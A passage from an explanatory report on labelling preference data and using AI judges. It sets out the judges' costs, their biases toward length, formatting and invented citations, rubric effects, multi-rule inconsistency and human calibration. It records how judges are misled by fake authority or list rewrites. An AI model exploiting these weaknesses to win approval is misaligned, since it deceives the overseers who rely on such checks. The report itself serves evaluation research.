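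Descriptive labels suit a developer who wants to learn what different users like, or to build a model that adapts to them. They are a poor way to enforce accuracy, because a rater who chooses the wrong year has broken no rule. Prescriptive labels suit facts, safety policies and any other behaviour that should be the same for everyone. If the developer publishes the guideline, outsiders can also object to the standard it sets. Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is to leave the choice between the two approaches open, because the labels then neither measure opinion properly nor follow a standard. HH-RLHF, with its brief instruction to pick the more helpful answer, seems close to that.

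Prescriptive guidelines can add biases through their examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks with questions written by crowd workers. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one word pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions repeated it. In one dataset about event duration, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing examples, the patterns became much less common, so the examples probably caused much of the repetition.

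The effect on preference labels could be smaller, because raters choose between answers rather than write questions. But if the long answer is wrong in every worked example, raters could easily learn to distrust length and over-correct. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool. Simply adding examples may not help, because the datasets where workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples. At half an hour each, 100 varied examples would take an expert 50 hours, a small part of the budget above.

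### Should style count?

The case for letting style count is that people have to read the answers. A correct explanation that nobody can follow isn't much use, and headings can help someone find the one step they need. Users also know better than a developer what they find readable. If most of them like lists, telling raters to ignore lists will produce a model that users like less and that is no more accurate.

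The case against is that users can't allow for errors they don't see. Polish makes a wrong answer more convincing, and someone who relies on it may not discover the error until much later, if ever. Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Someone who likes slightly fuller answers doesn't necessarily want them three times as long, but training on HelpSteer3's labels tripled the length of a model's answers.

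These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A useful test is whether the reader would still choose the polished answer after learning about its error. Most people who ask when a bridge opened presumably wouldn't. They chose the wrong year because they didn't know it was wrong, so correcting their choice respects what they wanted. When both answers are right, a preference for the clearer one passes the test.

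HREF's labels also show why one rule about length won't suit every request. For questions about a supplied text, the raters' majority chose the shorter answer 66% of the time and the longer one 28% of the time. For brainstorming, the majority chose the longer answer slightly more often, 50% to 44%. The answers came from many models, so differences in quality may explain part of this, but it makes sense that people want a short answer to a factual question and more ideas when they ask for ideas.

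A developer can therefore collect the two judgements separately. Fact-checkers following a strict guideline would choose the more accurate answer, and other people would choose the one they would rather read if both were equally accurate. Using different people matters because liking the writing can affect judgements of accuracy. The developer could then decide openly how much style counts, and change that later without paying for new labels. The second group doesn't need to judge every pair. Collecting twenty opinions on each of 1,000 varied pairs would take about 1,000 hours at HREF's pace, cost $28,000 to $90,000, and show where readers agree and disagree about style.

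## Do AI judges follow the same guidelines better than people?

AI judges cost far less than people, but there is little evidence that they follow guidelines about style any better. In the most direct test, warning them about length or formatting hardly changed how often they chose the right answer. They seem to do better than people mainly on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as finding bugs in code, where ChatGPT and CriticGPT outperformed OpenAI's contractors.

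### What an AI judge costs

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of prompting five models to choose between two answers. The highest agreement with human labels was 71.0%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a cost of about $0.001 per comparison. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, prompted the same way, reached 69.5% and cost about $0.015.

At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost $100 to $1,500, compared with $140,000 to $450,000 for quick human comparisons at Community Alignment's hourly rates. Even HREF's 80 cents per judgement is more than 50 times the higher AI price. Both models date from 2025. A judge that searches the web to check facts would cost more, but the gap is large enough that it should still cost less than people.

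Because AI labels are cheap, a developer who rewrites a rule can relabel the whole dataset instead of working out which labels the old rule affected. The judge also receives the same guidelines with every pair, so boredom and forgetting aren't a concern. But that consistency lasts only as long as the developer keeps the same model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can change when a new judge replaces the old one, even if the answers stay the same.

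### Telling the judge to ignore style

With a minimal prompt, most AI judges strongly favour formatting. Soumik gave the five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the markup that chat models use for headings, lists and bold text. The bias score was the share of pairs where the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share where it chose the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

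Two people judged 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference between 57% and 73% could be chance, but the difference between 57% and 97% is too large for that. Two people are also a weak baseline for human preference, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowd workers liked lists about as much as the reward models did.

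*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can reduce bias in AI judges. Each judge compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, mostly to questions about maths or common misconceptions. For three of the biases, a language model made the incorrect answer more attractive with invented citations, assertive wording or professional formatting, while the correct answer was left plain or hedged. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) chose between the answers under several conditions. In one, the prompt named the bias and warned against it. In another, the judge chose without a warning, examined its choice for the bias, and chose again.

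The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the three judges, with 500 pairs for each bias.

| What might mislead the judge | No warning | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Invented authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |

The warning didn't correct the judges' bias from length or formatting, much as telling students about the halo effect didn't correct their ratings of the instructor. It did reduce the bias from invented citations. Yin and colleagues suggest that the judges already know about such biases but don't use that knowledge unless the prompt mentions them. This is plausible for citations, because a judge that knows the right answer only has to stop deferring to the invented source. A rater who doesn't know when the bridge opened would gain much less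 from the same warning.

The second look worked better for length, and having another try at the problem doesn't fully explain the gain. Claude Opus 4.6's score on length rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when it checked its choice for a bias towards length, but only to 94.8% when it checked for "any systematic bias".

The three sets that the researchers built favor the remedies because the more attractive answer was always the wrong one, so a judge that learned to penalize all formatting or all citations would also score well. The questions also came from public benchmarks, which the judges may have seen in training, and no human raters judged the same pairs.

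Letting a judge check the facts for itself may not solve the problem either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. The judge that had also received a false assessment, presented as an expert's, gave the migration 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

### How often a new format reverses the choice

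*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases where people and AI judges disagreed to identify features of answers that might explain the disagreement. To test these features, the researchers took cases where people and the judge agreed, changed one feature of an answer at a time, and counted how often the judge's choice reversed.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that the 1,830 disagreements came from five public datasets. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% of separate tests when they changed its length. Mean reversal rates were 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for jargon.

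GPT-4o's strong reaction to lists is odd because it was nearly neutral about Markdown in Soumik's pairs. The difference may be that a comprehensive list looks more complete, whereas Soumik's formatted answers had the same content as the plain ones. A reversal is a fault only if people would have kept their original choice, and people who like lists might have changed theirs too.

The preprint's remedy, like Arena's style control, uses regression to remove each feature's estimated effect. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts. If the same rate applied to lists, the rewrite would still reverse GPT-4o's choice in about 27% of cases.

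### Criteria that favour the wrong answer

Detailed criteria can strengthen an AI judge's preference for polish. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes work from September 2026 in which Meta's researchers removed a section from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. AI judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each task. With these rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time. The criteria tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalize authors' deliberate omissions.

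Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. Over seven rounds, the experts' average on five papers not used in the revisions went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 above it. Meta then used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

Only 38 human judgements support the result. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. Those margins are too wide to be luck, so these readers probably found the writing better. But the comparisons tested the trained writer, not whether the rubrics agree with people on individual pairs, and they provide little evidence about factual errors. The method also assumes that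 the expert's version deserves the higher score. A rubric could score that version higher by rewarding any habit of human writers, even one that doesn't make the text more accurate.

In a smaller study, people and an AI judge using the same criteria broadly agreed. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI-written review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI-written one 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements, too few to measure the difference between the editors and GPT-5.5 well.

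### Long guidelines

A person may never finish a 300-page guideline. A model can read the whole text each time, but it may not apply every rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. They asked the judges whether each of 500 conversations broke any of the rules, and also asked about each rule separately.

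The judges were more lenient when they saw all 57 rules together than when they saw one at a time. In one conversation, a chat model told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set. The rules that every judge applied more leniently in the full set include those on being concise, expressing uncertainty and taking an objective point of view, all of which a guideline against eloquence would need.

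Liao and colleagues call a judgement inconsistent when the verdict on a whole set of rules doesn't match the verdicts on the individual rules. If any one rule is judged broken, the set should be judged broken too. Judgements were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had all 57.

Part of that rise may come from the arithmetic. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time when it sees a single rule. The chance of at least one false alarm is then:

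2 rules: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

57 rules: 1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68%

So the judge could be too strict on single rules rather than too lenient on the full set. The study has no human verdicts to show which is true. But the shift on individual rules doesn't depend on this arithmetic, and it is good evidence that the surrounding rules change how a judge applies each one.

Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, like a checklist, made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training Gemma 4 31B to match its own separate verdicts worked better, cutting its inconsistency on new conversations from 70.9% to 37.5%. When a model rewrote the rules, the two best versions both added an explicit order of priority and some exemptions. These made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and only 4.0% newly inconsistent. A clear priority order may therefore help AI judges for the same reason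 it should help people.

A developer can also ask an AI judge about one rule at a time. If each question cost as much as one of Soumik's comparisons, checking 57 rules would cost 6 to 86 cents, and the upper figure is more than HREF paid a person. Ten rules would cost 1 to 15 cents.

Worked examples need to be chosen as carefully for AI judges as for people. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge that saw mostly examples of acceptable answers accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 more on another. With balanced or mostly unacceptable examples, it stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. Even so, its agreement with people on which answers were acceptable was only fair, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the people themselves.

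### Why people still have to check

An AI judge repeats its mistakes across the whole dataset, and running it again does not provide the independent opinion that another rater would. It can also stop agreeing with people when the kind of answer it judges changes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used an AI judge that had agreed strongly with people on earlier stories. On stories by newer models, five versions of the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 87–99% of decisive comparisons on average, compared with 58% of human votes. The judge's preferences also hardly varied, while people's varied a good deal.

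Many AI judges approve too readily. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on feedback about faulty Python programs. Most of them almost always accepted the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

Human labels can measure this error and correct for it. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and 70% of all answers are correct. It will approve:

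0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%

A developer who knows the two approval rates can work backwards to the true share:

(0.845 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.70

Only people who check answers against the facts can supply those rates. Estimating the 60% to within five points requires about 370 wrong answers, so if 30% of answers are wrong, experts have to check about 1,230. At 12 minutes each, that takes roughly 250 hours and costs $7,000 to $22,000 at the hourly rates above. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a similar correction that needed about 200 hours of human labelling and cut the largest error in the estimates to 1.2%.

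This calculation corrects the average but not the individual labels, which a reward model learns from. To find the wrongly approved answers, a developer could have people check the pairs on which the judge changes its choice after a second look, along with a random sample of the rest, because a judge can also be consistently wrong.
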